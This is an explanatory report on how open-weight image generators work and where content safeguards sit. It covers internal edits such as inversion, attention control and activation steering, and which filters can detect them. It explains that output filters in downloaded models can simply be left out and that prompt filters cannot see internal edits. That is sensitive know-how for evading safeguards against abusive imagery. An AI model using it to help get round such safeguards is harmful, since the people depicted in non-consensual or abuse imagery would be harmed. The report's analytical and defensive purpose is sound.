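# Internal Edits During Generation and the Content Safeguards of Open-Weight Image Models

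## How image generators work and where safeguards are placed

An image generator is a computer program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Photorealistic generators reached a wide public in 2022, when OpenAI released DALL·E 2 in April and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August. Studios now use them to draft storyboards, and shops use them to make product photographs. Some people use them to make sexual pictures of people without their consent, which researchers call non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), or child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Many developers therefore add content safeguards, which are measures meant to keep a generator from producing or showing certain pictures.

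A hosted image model stays on its operator's computers, and users reach it only through the operator's service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, called weights, and run the model on their own computer. Many safeguards check the text that goes in or the picture that comes out. Someone running an open-weight model can also make an internal edit, which changes the intermediate numbers from which the picture forms but leaves the weights unchanged. People use internal edits to retouch ordinary photographs, and safeguards that check only the text or the finished picture may not detect them.

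### One picture, from prompt to pixels

Stable Diffusion turns a prompt such as "a blue teapot on a wooden table" into an image using the design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Many later models use the same basic design.

A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one for each word. The program then generates an array of random numbers called the starting latent, which does not depict anything yet. A latent is a compressed representation of a picture. With a compression factor of 8 per side, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels corresponds to a grid of 128 by 128 cells with a few numbers in each. Working on the smaller grid saves a lot of computing.

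Next comes the denoiser, the network that does most of the work. It takes in the latent, the step number and the text vectors, and puts out an estimate of the noise in the latent. The program removes part of that noise and feeds the result back in. One round looks like this:

$$z_{t-1} = a_t\, z_t - b_t\, \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$$

Here $z_t$ is the latent with $t$ rounds left, $c$ is the encoded prompt, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser with weights $\theta$. The numbers $a_t$ and $b_t$ come from a fixed schedule that sets how much noise should remain after each round. Some versions also add a little fresh noise each round. The teapot's position and outline tend to settle early, while the glaze and the wood grain settle late. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), which announces an open-weight model released that October, reports timings at 50 rounds for the base version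 and 16 for a faster one. After the last round, a decoder turns the clean latent into pixels in a single pass.

To train the denoiser, Rombach and colleagues compressed real pictures, added known noise $\epsilon$, and had the network learn to predict that noise by minimizing the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2$. Any ability the model has to draw teapots is a by-product of this training and is stored in the weights $\theta$.

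In their design, the prompt enters the denoiser through cross-attention layers. In each layer, every cell of the latent produces a query vector, and every word vector produces a key and a value. The layer compares queries with keys and gives each cell a weighted mixture of the values, $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d})\,V$, where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ collect the three sets of vectors and $d$ is the length of a query. Cells where the pot is forming can thus draw heavily on "blue" and "teapot", and cells below them on "wooden". These intermediate values, called activations, exist only while the network runs, and a normal program discards them.

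Seen from outside, the whole procedure is one function:

$$x = M(p, z)$$

An image generator takes a prompt $p$ and starting noise $z$ and produces a picture $x$. The same $p$ and $z$ give the same picture, provided that any noise added during generation is also the same. If $p$ asks for a teapot, changing only $z$ gives a different teapot. Many current models also accept photographs as input for editing. An operator who inspects only $p$ and $x$ does not see the steps in between, of which there may be 50, each with its own latent and activations.

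### Flow models, video and pictures made of tokens

Many newer generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the latent should move between noise and picture. Each step computes $z_{t-\Delta} = z_t - \Delta\, v_\theta(z_t, t, c)$, where $v_\theta$ is the predicted velocity, $\Delta$ is the step size, and $t$ runs from 1 (pure noise) down to 0. Black Forest Labs' model card *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* (a model card is the description a developer publishes with the weights) identifies that model as a flow-matching model. The route from text encoder to decoder is the same, and the word "denoiser" covers both kinds of network, but a detector or steering method built around noise estimates would need adapting.

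A typical video generator adds time to the latent, so the grid becomes a stack covering many frames. The network refines the frames together, which helps keep the teapot from changing shape as the camera moves. Image and video models are also becoming less distinct. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026), for example, describes a single architecture that learns from images, video and audio at once.

Most open-weight image models in wide use are diffusion models, which start from noise. NVIDIA's new model instead builds a picture token by token, the way a language model writes a sentence, as Faisal reported in *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model* (2026). The formula $x = M(p, z)$ still fits if $z$ stands for the random draws that select each token. But the model has no noisy latent, so safeguards that inspect one can't be used on it.

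### Where each safeguard sits

Safeguards can act at almost any point on this route, or earlier, while the model is being developed. In training-data filtering, the developer removes unwanted pictures from the training set so that they never influence $\theta$. In concept erasure, the developer changes $\theta$ after training so that the model no longer produces a chosen concept. Companies often call this safety fine-tuning. Stability AI's transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025 mentions both fine-tuning and "safety LoRAs". A LoRA, or adapter, is a small add-on file of weights that changes what a model produces.

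Other safeguards apply after a user enters a prompt. A prompt filter checks $p$ before generation starts. Steering adjusts the denoiser's estimate or its activations at each step to push the output away from an unwanted property. *Safe Latent Diffusion* introduced an early method of this kind, which needs no outside classifier because it uses what the model has already learned about inappropriate images. In-generation detection reads the latents or activations to flag unwanted content while the image is still forming. An output classifier checks $x$ before the user sees it. Account monitoring tracks one customer's requests over days or months.

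| Safeguard | What it acts on | Where it resides |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | The training set, before training | In the weights, through what they never learned |
| Concept erasure, safety fine-tuning | $\theta$, after training | In the weights |
| Prompt filter | $p$ | Separate code |
| Steering | The denoiser's estimates or activations, during generation | Usually separate code |
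| In-generation detection | $z_t$ or activations, during generation | Separate code |
| Output classifier | $x$ | Separate code |
| Account monitoring | One user's requests over time | The operator's records |

The right-hand column matters most for open-weight models. Anyone who copies the weights automatically gets the effects of data filtering and concept erasure, while the safeguards listed below those two rows are programs that someone must choose to run. Steering is the hardest to classify, because a developer could train a model to imitate its own steered output and so move the effect into $\theta$.

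A safeguard in the weights is not necessarily permanent. As Kamachee, Casper and colleagues point out in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), enough further training can teach a model what its developer filtered out. A model's tamper resistance is how much effort this takes. An internal edit raises a different problem because it leaves $\theta$ unchanged.

### A service and a downloaded copy

The operator of a hosted model can run every safeguard in the table. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's image tools produce 4 billion pictures a week. Users of these tools send in text or photographs and get pictures back, but they have no access to the latents.

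DALL·E 2 already had most of these safeguards in 2022. According to Kamachee and colleagues, OpenAI reported filtering the training data, blocking prompts that contained explicit content or celebrities' names, and checking the generated images. OpenAI also required registration, suspended suspicious users and kept updating the system. Researchers later got some sexual content past these measures, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL·E 2 at scale to make NCII of particular people.

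Stability AI's safeguards for its hosted service include text filters, image classifiers and a check of every uploaded picture against a database of known CSAM. Moderators review flagged prompts and pictures, along with a sample of unflagged ones, and can warn users or close accounts. Business customers can attach an identifier to each request so that Stability AI can trace misuse to one of the customer's users. All of these measures require a server that receives the requests. According to its *Stable Safety* page, the company filters training data for the models it develops, and filters prompts and outputs in its hosted applications.

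The operator of a hosted model controls every step but may not use that control well. Kamachee and colleagues note that people misused the image-editing feature of Grok, a hosted model from the company xAI, on a large scale from late December 2025. When people run a downloaded copy of a model instead, its developer loses most of the opportunity to intervene.

When a user downloads the model, their own machine runs $M$, and any filters are further parts of the same program. Black Forest Labs states that FLUX 3 Image Klein runs on gaming graphics cards with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory, and that the faster version makes a one-megapixel picture in under nine seconds on a mid-range card. The company acknowledges in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that others can deploy openly released models without the developer's oversight and without appropriate safeguards, and that nobody can withdraw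 every copy if a weakness is found later.

An open-weight model can also be offered as a hosted service. NVIDIA hosts one of the small FLUX.2 models, and its *flux 2 klein 4b* page points to separate guardrail models that run before and after generation. These checks apply to users of the service but not to those who download the same weights. Paid licences fall between hosted services and open downloads. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) offers companies FLUX weights that they can license, adapt and run on their own infrastructure. These companies have much the same technical freedom as a hobbyist who downloads a model, but the developer knows who they are and has a contract with them.

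### The safety classifier of 2022

Stable Diffusion was the first widely used model to raise this problem. Stability AI announced a controlled release for researchers and opened the model to everyone 12 days later. Rando, Paleka and colleagues report in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) that the safety classifier was added to the code only three days before the public release, without documentation. They used the source code to determine how it worked.

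The classifier ran after the decoder. It passed the finished picture through CLIP, a network from OpenAI that maps pictures and captions to vectors in a shared space, so that a photograph of a teapot is close to the word "teapot". It then measured the cosine similarity (how nearly two vectors point the same way) between the picture's vector and each of 17 fixed vectors representing unwanted concepts. If any similarity exceeded the threshold for that concept, the program blacked out the picture. If the picture was close to any of three further "special care" vectors, the program lowered the thresholds for all 17 concepts.

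The code contained the vectors but not the words they represented. The developers told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Without those words, somebody building an application on Stable Diffusion could not tell what the filter covered. It covered sexual content but not violence or gore.

For internal edits, the classifier's position matters more than its quality. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described the classifier as "included by default in the overall software package", with parameters that users could readily adjust. It was a separate program that received $x$ after $M$ had finished, and the denoiser worked just as well without it. Anyone who had downloaded the system could leave the classifier out, which Kamachee and colleagues call trivial.

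According to the announcement, the classifier was meant to remove pictures that the *user* might not want. An optional filter is a sensible design for that purpose, like a junk-mail folder. Schramowski (2023), in the supplement to *Safe Latent Diffusion*, similarly judged that the classifier raised too many false alarms for the paper's experiments but was suitable for warning users. It does almost nothing to stop a user who wants the forbidden picture, because that user decides whether it runs. Rando and colleagues concluded that careful selection of the training data would probably prevent more unsafe use than any output filter could.

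### What ships with open weights in 2026

Black Forest Labs, whose founders include Rombach and Blattmann, now publishes one of the fuller accounts of an open release. Its FLUX.2 models have two safeguards built into their weights. According to the FLUX.2 klein model card, the company filtered sexual material out of the training data and removed known CSAM with help from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against online child abuse. It then fine-tuned the models in several rounds to suppress certain concepts, both when generating images from text and when editing uploaded photographs. Stable Diffusion had nothing comparable when it was released in 2022.

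The filters are still separate programs in the repository that check inputs and outputs. The licence for the larger klein models, with 9 billion parameters, requires users to run these filters or review pictures by hand. For the 4-billion-parameter models, which are the smallest and easiest to run at home, the company only encourages this. The card for the 4-billion base model forbids NCII, but under its own terms nothing in the card restricts the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no rules about content.

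Enforcement is also weak for the larger models. According to the model card for the 32-billion-parameter FLUX.2 [dev], reproduced on Unsloth's *FLUX.2 dev* page, Black Forest Labs may contact known deployers at random to verify that they use filters or manual review. Such checks can reach a business with a website but are unlikely to reach someone running the model privately on their own graphics card. Black Forest Labs asks visitors to its official download page, *FLUX.2-dev*, to share contact details and accept the licence before downloading the weights. Unsloth, a third party, has republished the unmodified weights under the same terms but without that gate.

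Marks that show an image's origin follow the same pattern. The FLUX.2 code includes an example of a pixel watermark, and Black Forest Labs' hosted service attaches signed metadata to each image a user downloads. Stability AI acknowledged in its report that it had not built such marks into the generation process for its openly released models.

Few developers of open video models describe even this much. Kamachee and colleagues reviewed the technical reports of ten popular open-weight video model families and wrote to all ten developers. None reported safety fine-tuning or concept erasure. Two mentioned filtering sexual content from the training data, one in a single sentence and the other only by email. Outsiders cannot tell whether any developers did more than they reported.

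Outside testers evaluated the FLUX.2 safeguards before release, and Black Forest Labs reports far fewer failures than in rival open-weight models. The company concedes that the tests could not directly measure resistance to modifications such as fine-tuning or adapters. All the attacks it lists used a prompt or an uploaded picture, and none changed a latent or an activation during generation.

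## How an image can be edited from inside the generator

Changing one word of a prompt can alter more of a picture than intended. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) generated a lemon cake, then changed "lemon" to "pumpkin" and kept the same starting noise. The new cake had a completely different shape. Preserving most of a picture requires carrying over more than the noise from the original, and researchers developed internal edits to do this.

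Suppose a photographer has a picture of a sunny street and wants to show the same street in the rain. Latent editing reuses part of the photograph's latent. Inversion computes numbers from which the generator would reproduce the photograph. Activation editing copies or shifts values inside the denoiser while it runs. The street is only an example, and the measurements come from the researchers' own test pictures.

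### Adding noise and removing it again

The simplest latent edit partly covers the photograph with noise and then cleans it up under a new prompt. An encoder, the counterpart of the decoder, compresses the photograph into a clean latent $z_0$. The program then mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_k = r_k\, z_0 + s_k\, \epsilon$$

The numbers $r_k$ and $s_k$ set how much picture and how much noise the mixture contains at step $k$. From there, the denoiser runs its remaining rounds as usual, with a prompt that mentions rain. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method with models that worked directly on pixels, but it also applies to latents.

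Noise hides fine detail before it hides large shapes. A moderate amount would hide the sharp shadows and the dry texture of the road but leave the outlines of the buildings. The denoiser would then fill in new detail to match the prompt. The street stays sunny if there is too little noise, while too much gives the photographer a realistic picture of a different rainy street.

Meng and colleagues measured this trade-off by turning rough colored brushstrokes into realistic pictures. As they added more noise, the pictures became more realistic but less similar to the strokes. The best balance lay about 30 to 60 percent of the way to pure noise. They also proved an upper bound on how much the result can differ from the input, and the bound grows with the noise.

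No amount of noise is quite right for the street, because the numerals on the clock are fine detail like the shadows, and noise that removes one probably removes the other. In *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*, Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023) saw this problem when they tried SDEdit on photographs of people, where faces and backgrounds changed along with the parts they meant to edit.

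### Refilling part of a picture

Another latent edit, called inpainting, protects the rest of the picture with a mask. The mask $m$ is a grid containing 1 where the photographer wants new content and 0 elsewhere. After each round of denoising, the program combines two latents:

$$z_{t-1} = m \odot z_{t-1}^{\text{new}} + (1-m) \odot z_{t-1}^{\text{orig}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means cell-by-cell multiplication. The new latent comes from the denoiser, and the original latent is the photograph with that step's level of noise added. At each step, the program overwrites everything outside the mask with the original latent.

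Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*, filled masked regions of pixels using a model that had not been trained to fill holes. Because they changed only the generation procedure, the method worked with masks of any shape. *Blended Latent Diffusion under Attention Control for Real-World Video Editing* (2024) describes the latent version, in which the program first shrinks the mask to the size of the latent grid.

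The plain procedure often fills a hole with content that matches the surrounding texture but makes no sense in the picture. In one example from Lugmayr and colleagues, the model filled a hole in a photograph of a dog with fur where fur did not belong. The program adds noise to the original pixels without regard to what the model has just generated, so the two parts keep failing to match. To fix this, Lugmayr and colleagues added a little noise to the combined picture and denoised it again, which gave the model more chances to make the parts match. The benefit leveled off at about ten repeats.

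For the street, the photographer could mask the road and the sky. The buildings would stay the same, but they would still be in bright sunshine above a wet road. Extending the mask over the buildings would let the light change, but the model would then have to generate new buildings. Mokady and colleagues point out that masking discards the structure of whatever is under the mask. When they used mask-based methods to replace the apples in a basket with kittens, the size of the basket changed too.

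Even the protected area may change. *High-Resolution Image Editing via Multi-Stage Blended Diffusion* (2022) reports that latent blending can match the original photograph poorly because the encoder loses detail. The latent grid is also too coarse for a mask to follow a thin railing.

### Working back to the starting latent

DDIM inversion looks for the particular starting latent from which the model would have generated the photograph. It relies on the deterministic way of generating pictures that Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) introduced in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, usually shortened to DDIM. Because the program adds no fresh noise during generation, one can in principle run the steps backward. Rearranging the denoising formula gives

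$$z_t = \frac{z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)}{a_t}$$

The trouble is that $z_t$ appears on both sides. To find the noisier latent, the denoiser needs that same latent as its input. As *Task-Oriented Diffusion Inversion for High-Fidelity Text-based Editing* (2024) explains, DDIM inversion gets around this by feeding in the latent it already has:

$$z_t \approx \frac{z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1}, t, c)}{a_t}$$

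This works well if neighboring latents are similar enough that the denoiser predicts nearly the same noise for both. They are never identical, though, and *FreeInv* (2025) traces the reconstruction error to the difference between the predictions. The errors add up over the steps, so the path back to the picture drifts away from the path that led to the starting latent.

Smaller steps reduce the error. When Song and colleagues inverted and regenerated test photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, the mean squared error was 0.014 with 10 steps and 0.0001 with 500, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 12 percent and 1 percent of the full range. Fast generators that need only a few steps are harder to invert this way because their neighboring latents are further apart.

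Prompts make matters worse. Song and colleagues' model took no text, whereas text-to-image programs commonly use classifier-free guidance to strengthen the prompt's effect. At each step the denoiser makes one prediction with the prompt $c$ and another with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the program exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)]$$

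Stable Diffusion's default guidance scale $w$ is 7.5. Mokady and colleagues found that guidance this strong also magnifies the small errors from inversion. With $w = 1$, the inverted latent roughly reproduced the photograph, but useful edits needed a larger value.

Their solution, null-text inversion, first inverts the photograph with $w = 1$ and records the latent at every step. It then generates the picture again at full guidance, adjusting the embedding of the empty prompt at each step until the latents match the recording. This took about a minute per photograph on a data-center graphics card and left the model's weights unchanged. The reconstruction came close to the limit set by the encoder and decoder. The method does not try to recover detail that the encoder loses, which is missing from $z_0$ before inversion begins.

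Later researchers have adapted the idea to other controls. *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, adjusts the neutral setting of a style control instead of the empty prompt. Adjusting both at once gave worse results.

Inversion gives the photographer a starting latent that regenerates roughly the same sunny street. The edit comes from generating again from that latent with rain in the prompt. Much of the layout carries over, but the buildings can still shift, as the pumpkin cake example shows. Stronger guidance would make the rain heavier but also move the latents further from the recorded path, so the clock tower might bend or lose its numerals.

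### Learning a word for one subject

Textual inversion keeps hold of a subject and lets go of the rest of the photograph. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, took three to five pictures of an object and searched for a word embedding, the vector that stands for a word before the text encoder processes it. In the report's notation, they solved

$$e^* = \arg\min_e\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(e))\|^2$$

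where $c(e)$ is the encoded prompt with the new embedding $e$ in it. This is the same error that developers minimize when they train a denoiser, averaged over the sample pictures and random noise. But here the weights $\theta$ stay fixed, and only the one vector changes. Learning a concept took about two hours.

The photographer could learn an embedding for the clock tower from a few pictures and then ask for that tower in the rain. The tower would be recognizable, but probably from a new angle and with different buildings around it. It might also have an extra window, because Gal and colleagues say the method captures the essence of a subject better than its exact shape. Still, the method captured details that are hard to put into words. When they asked people to describe objects well enough for an artist to recreate them, the descriptions lost details such as the color pattern of a teapot.

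Textual inversion can go too far in a less obvious way. An embedding far from those of ordinary words can reproduce its subject more closely, but the image then follows the rest of the prompt less closely. The tower would look right, but the sky would stay blue even if the prompt asked for another color. Gal and colleagues found this trade-off in automatic scores and in a user study with 600 responses to each of two questionnaires. Using two or three learned words for a subject instead of one did little to improve the likeness and made editing harder. Researchers have since used textual inversion to test whether a model can still produce a concept that its developer tried to erase.

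### Copying attention maps

In the denoiser's cross-attention layers, an attention map, $A = \mathrm{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d})$, gives how strongly each cell draws on each word. Hertz and colleagues noticed that these maps largely determine the layout of a picture. For instance, the map for "bear" is strongest where the bear appears, and it already shows the bear's rough shape in the early steps.

Prompt-to-Prompt generates two pictures in parallel from the same starting noise, one with the original prompt and one with the edited prompt. At each step, the program copies the attention maps from the original run into the edited run, while the values $V$ still come from the edited prompt. The maps determine where things go, and the values determine what they look like. If the edited prompt has extra words, the program copies the maps only for the words both prompts share.

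This works well for the street. Hertz and colleagues added snow to a generated picture of a car at the side of a street, or changed the lighting, and the scene stayed in place. Conference slides by Mokady and colleagues show snowy, flooded and sunset versions of a generated street. The photographer could also multiply the map for "rain" by a number to get a drizzle or a downpour, much as Hertz and colleagues adjusted the amount of snow on a mountain.

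Copying the maps at every step can preserve too much of the original layout. When Hertz and colleagues changed the bicycle in a prompt to a car and copied all the maps, the picture still showed a bicycle. Copying the maps only in the earlier steps let the new object take its own shape. Adding rain changes few shapes in a picture, but adding a flood deep enough to hide the ground floors might run into the same problem. The maps were also coarse, and the method couldn't move an object to another part of the picture.

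Editing a real photograph this way requires inverting it first. Mokady and colleagues combined null-text inversion with Prompt-to-Prompt and asked 50 people to compare the results with those of three other text-only methods. Participants preferred the combination in 65.1 percent of cases and SDEdit in 14.5 percent. They judged how well each picture matched the requested edit and kept the original details, so the result is good evidence that the combination works for everyday retouching, but it does not show that the unedited parts stayed identical.

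Attention maps can also replace a hand-drawn mask. *ReFlex* (2025), which works with flow models, takes the map for a word the user picks, smooths it and turns it into a mask. It then blends the original and edited latents with the inpainting formula. A user could limit a change to the road this way without drawing around it.

### Adding a direction to activations

Activation steering changes the numbers inside the network more directly:

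$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activation that a layer produces for one part of the picture or one word. The direction $v$ is a list of numbers, as long as $h$, that represents a property such as rain. The strength $\alpha$ is a single number chosen by the user, and a negative value steers away from the property. The next layer receives $h'$ in place of $h$. (This $v$ has nothing to do with the velocity $v_\theta$ of a flow model.)

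A common way to find $v$, as Facchiano, Lenssen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Steering Fields*, is to record activations for many examples with the property and many without it, and subtract one average from the other. Imagine an activation with only two numbers, the first for wetness and the second for how crisp the buildings look. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and few of them have such a tidy meaning. If the average is $(5, 3)$ for rainy streets and $(1, 4)$ for sunny ones, then

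$$v = (5,3) - (1,4) = (4,-1)$$

Suppose the photographer's street has the activation $h = (2, 5)$. Steering gives these results:

| Strength $\alpha$ | New activation $h'$ | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (0, 5.5) | A drier street |
| 0 | (2, 5) | No change |
| 0.5 | (4, 4.5) | Some rain, slightly softer buildings |
| 1 | (6, 4) | Heavy rain, softer buildings |
| 3 | (14, 2) | Values far outside the normal range, so the picture may break down |

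The buildings soften because the second entry of $v$ is −1. Rain makes distant buildings look hazy, so the buildings in the rainy examples were less crisp on average, and the subtraction captured this haze along with the wetness. Using the same streets in both kinds of weather would remove accidental differences between the two sets, but not the haze caused by rain. Steering does not change the prompt, the starting noise or the weights, but nothing in the formula preserves the buildings the way copied attention maps do.

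A single direction also has to serve for the whole process, from noise to finished picture. Facchiano and colleagues argue that this is a poor fit, since an activation in an early, noisy step looks little like one near the end. Their method, Steering Fields, works out a new direction at every step from the current latent. It applies the correction to a flow model's predicted velocity:

$$v_\theta(z_t,t,c_{\text{sun}}) + \alpha\,[\,v_\theta(z_t,t,c_{\text{rain}}) - v_\theta(z_t,t,c_{\text{sun}})\,]$$

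The formula has the same form as $h + \alpha v$, but it changes the path of the latent rather than the activations. There is therefore no layer to choose, but the denoiser must run at least twice per step. Facchiano and colleagues developed the method mainly as a safety measure and also tested it as a photo editor.

For photographs, the program begins with a partly noised latent, as SDEdit does, and skips inversion. On a benchmark of 700 pictures and edits, Steering Fields had the best score for matching the requested description, 0.271, compared with 0.260 for FlowEdit, the nearest rival. It also scored higher than FlowEdit, 0.770 to 0.702, when a second model was used to check whether the picture matched the prompt, although the margins of error on those two figures overlap. It scored lower on similarity to the original photograph, with 0.809 against 0.865 for FlowEdit and 0.919 for StableFlow,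 a method that uses inversion. StableFlow had the lowest score for matching the description. For the street, I expect Steering Fields would give more convincing rain and StableFlow would keep the buildings closer to the photograph.

### Where and when to steer in transformers and video models

Many newer denoisers are transformers, which divide the latent into patches called tokens and pass them through a long stack of similar blocks. The steering formula still applies, but an editor has to choose where in a block to add the direction. A typical block calculates a change $F(h)$ and adds it to its input, so its output is $h + F(h)$.

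*SHIFT* (2026) compares steering $F(h)$ alone with steering the whole output. In a matched pair of sunny and rainy prompts, the activations may already differ before they reach the block. Steering the output can correct this earlier difference as well as any the block adds, while steering $F(h)$ alone leaves the earlier one in place. In its experiments, steering the output suppressed a chosen concept at least as well and did less damage to other concepts. The method acts on the text tokens in selected blocks and adapts the steering strength.

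The effect of an edit also depends on when it is made. *SteeringDiffusion* (2026) concentrates its changes in the late steps, when the layout has settled, and has an adjustable setting that balances the original content against a new style. This approach would suit adding a wet sheen to the road. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) found steering most useful in the early, noisy steps, when the overall structure forms. These results are compatible, since the first method aims at style and the second at the general quality of a video. Steering toward rain from the first step risks moving the buildings, but starting very late may produce gray light and no puddles.

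The video experiments also showed that position matters. They used a small version of Wan 2.1, an open-weight video model in which a few places in the activations hold extremely large values. Changing one such place, where the peak was 59 times the average, improved the videos, while changing a place without such a peak did almost nothing or made them slightly worse. Steering the tokens at boundary positions worked better than steering those of the first frame, and steering interior tokens lowered the quality. These experiments did not try to add anything to a scene, so the best positions for adding rain could be different.

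### Internal edits and changes to the weights

The photographer could also make the street rainy by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on pictures of rainy streets. This changes $\theta$, so later pictures of streets would tend to come out wet even when nobody asked for rain. An adapter, stored in an add-on file, could have the same effect for as long as it is loaded. In the common LoRA design, the adapter changes a layer's weight matrix $W$ to $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are much thinner matrices.

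Some earlier editing methods fine-tuned the model separately for each photograph. Mokady and colleagues avoided this because it means storing a full copy of the model for every picture and can damage what the model has already learned. With an internal edit there is no new model to store, and what remains to save or share depends on the method:

| Method | What changes | What the user can keep for reuse |
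|---|---|---|
| Partial noising | The latent from which denoising starts | Nothing but the finished picture |
| Inpainting | Part of the latent at every step | A mask |
| DDIM inversion | The starting latent | A latent for one photograph |
| Textual inversion | One word embedding | A short vector for one subject |
| Attention control | Attention maps during one run | The maps, for one layout |
| Activation steering | Activations during a run | A direction that works on many pictures |
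| Adapter | Extra weights | A small weights file |
| Fine-tuning | The model's own weights | A new copy of the model |

Steering and weight changes overlap more than the table suggests. Many layers calculate $h = Wx + b$, where $x$ is the layer's input and the bias $b$ is a stored list of numbers. Adding a constant $\alpha v$ to $h$ is the same as replacing $b$ with $b + \alpha v$, so someone could save a fixed steering direction as a small change to the weights. This doesn't work if the direction varies with the step or the picture, as in Steering Fields. *SteeringDiffusion* is a mixed case because it trains a small extra component that turns each prompt into a steering signal.

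People can also combine these methods. Gal and colleagues used their learned words for masked editing in latent space without further changes to the model. The photographer could do the same with the clock tower, or load an adapter for rainy scenes and use attention maps to keep the buildings where they are.

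## What each safeguard can detect: the argument from access

Someone can make the example street rainy without typing the word "rain", for instance by adding a rain direction to the activations. Whether a safeguard could detect the rain depends on which parts of the process it can access. Actually detecting it also depends on other factors, such as how accurate the safeguard is and whether anyone runs it.

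### What a prompt filter receives

The formula $x = M(p, z)$ needs one more variable to cover internal edits:

$$x = M(p, z, u)$$

Here $u$ stands for everything else the user changes during generation, such as a word embedding or an activation. A prompt filter computes a function $g(p)$, which does not depend on $z$ or $u$, so it returns the same result for every picture made from the same prompt. If the prompt is "a street", the result is the same for a sunny street and for one that steering has made rainy. A more accurate filter would not help, because the prompt contains no information about the rain.

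An operator might still treat an empty prompt or an unknown word as suspicious, but people also use both for ordinary retouching, so blocking them would block a lot of harmless work. In textual inversion, the learned word appears in the prompt, but its meaning is in a vector that a plain-text filter never receives. A filter that reads the encoded prompt would have access to that meaning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a classifier of this kind in *InGuard*, but tested it on ordinary written prompts.

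On a hosted service, users normally can't set $u$ at all, and the operator can check any photograph they upload before generation starts.

### What an output classifier receives

An output classifier computes a function $h(x)$ of the finished picture, so it returns the same result whether a prompt or a steering direction led to that picture. Researchers rely on this when they test whether a model can still produce a concept that someone tried to remove. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) introduced everyday concepts such as airplanes through text prompts, learned embeddings and inverted latents. In all three cases, it used the same object detector to count how often the concept appeared in the finished pictures. This comparison depends on the detector also working on pictures that did not come from prompts.

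Prompt filters and output classifiers do not share one blind spot, though people sometimes claim they do. A classifier can find an airplane in a finished picture without reading the latents. Wang and colleagues come close to the mistaken claim when they describe a guardrail made of both as "blind to the model's own representations". Their description is literally true, since neither part reads latents or activations.

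Their own measurements support this. They ran 10,000 prompts through five open-weight models and counted a request as safe if the final picture was safe or the guardrail blocked it. The share of safe requests was 44 to 57 percent without a guardrail and 97 to 99 percent with an ordinary guardrail, made up of a prompt classifier and an image classifier. InGuard, which works inside the generator, did about as well. The ordinary guardrail blocked 9 to 11 percent of harmless requests, noticeably more than InGuard disturbed. Its image classifier also had an advantage because it was trained on data from the same pipeline as the test, and every request was made as text. The result shows that a guardrail can do well on prompted pictures without reading the model's internals, but it does not test internal edits directly.

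Access to more information also helps safeguards for language models. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that output filters have more information than prompt filters, but they also prove that, under cryptographic assumptions, either kind can fail.

An internal edit may, however, produce pictures that look different from prompted ones. Strong steering can distort a picture, and a classifier might do badly on the result. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 pictures. Classifiers trained only on real-world images did worse on AI-generated ones, which more often had an artistic style or showed several pictures in a grid. The generated pictures came from a public gallery, so it remains unclear whether internal edits make the problem worse.

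Some harms are also not visible in $x$. A picture of the example street under water is harmless until someone posts it as news of a flood. *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026) tests commercial generators on such pictures, which look benign but present a false claim as credible evidence. Similarly, an intimate picture does not show whether the person in it consented to it.

### How often output classifiers are wrong

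Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, compared three moderation systems with human judgments of 1,500 generated pictures. These are the results for OpenAI's system when it flagged every picture with a score above 0.5:

| Category | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 98.2% | 30.4% | 0.92 |
| Violence | 93.4% | 68.6% | 0.94 |
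| Self-harm | 93.3% | 14.9% | 0.95 |
| Hate speech | 3.5% | 4.3% | 0.49 |
| Stereotypes | 5.2% | 8.2% | 0.47 |

Precision is the share of flagged pictures that people judged harmful. Recall is the share of harmful pictures that the system flagged. AUC is the chance that a random harmful picture gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

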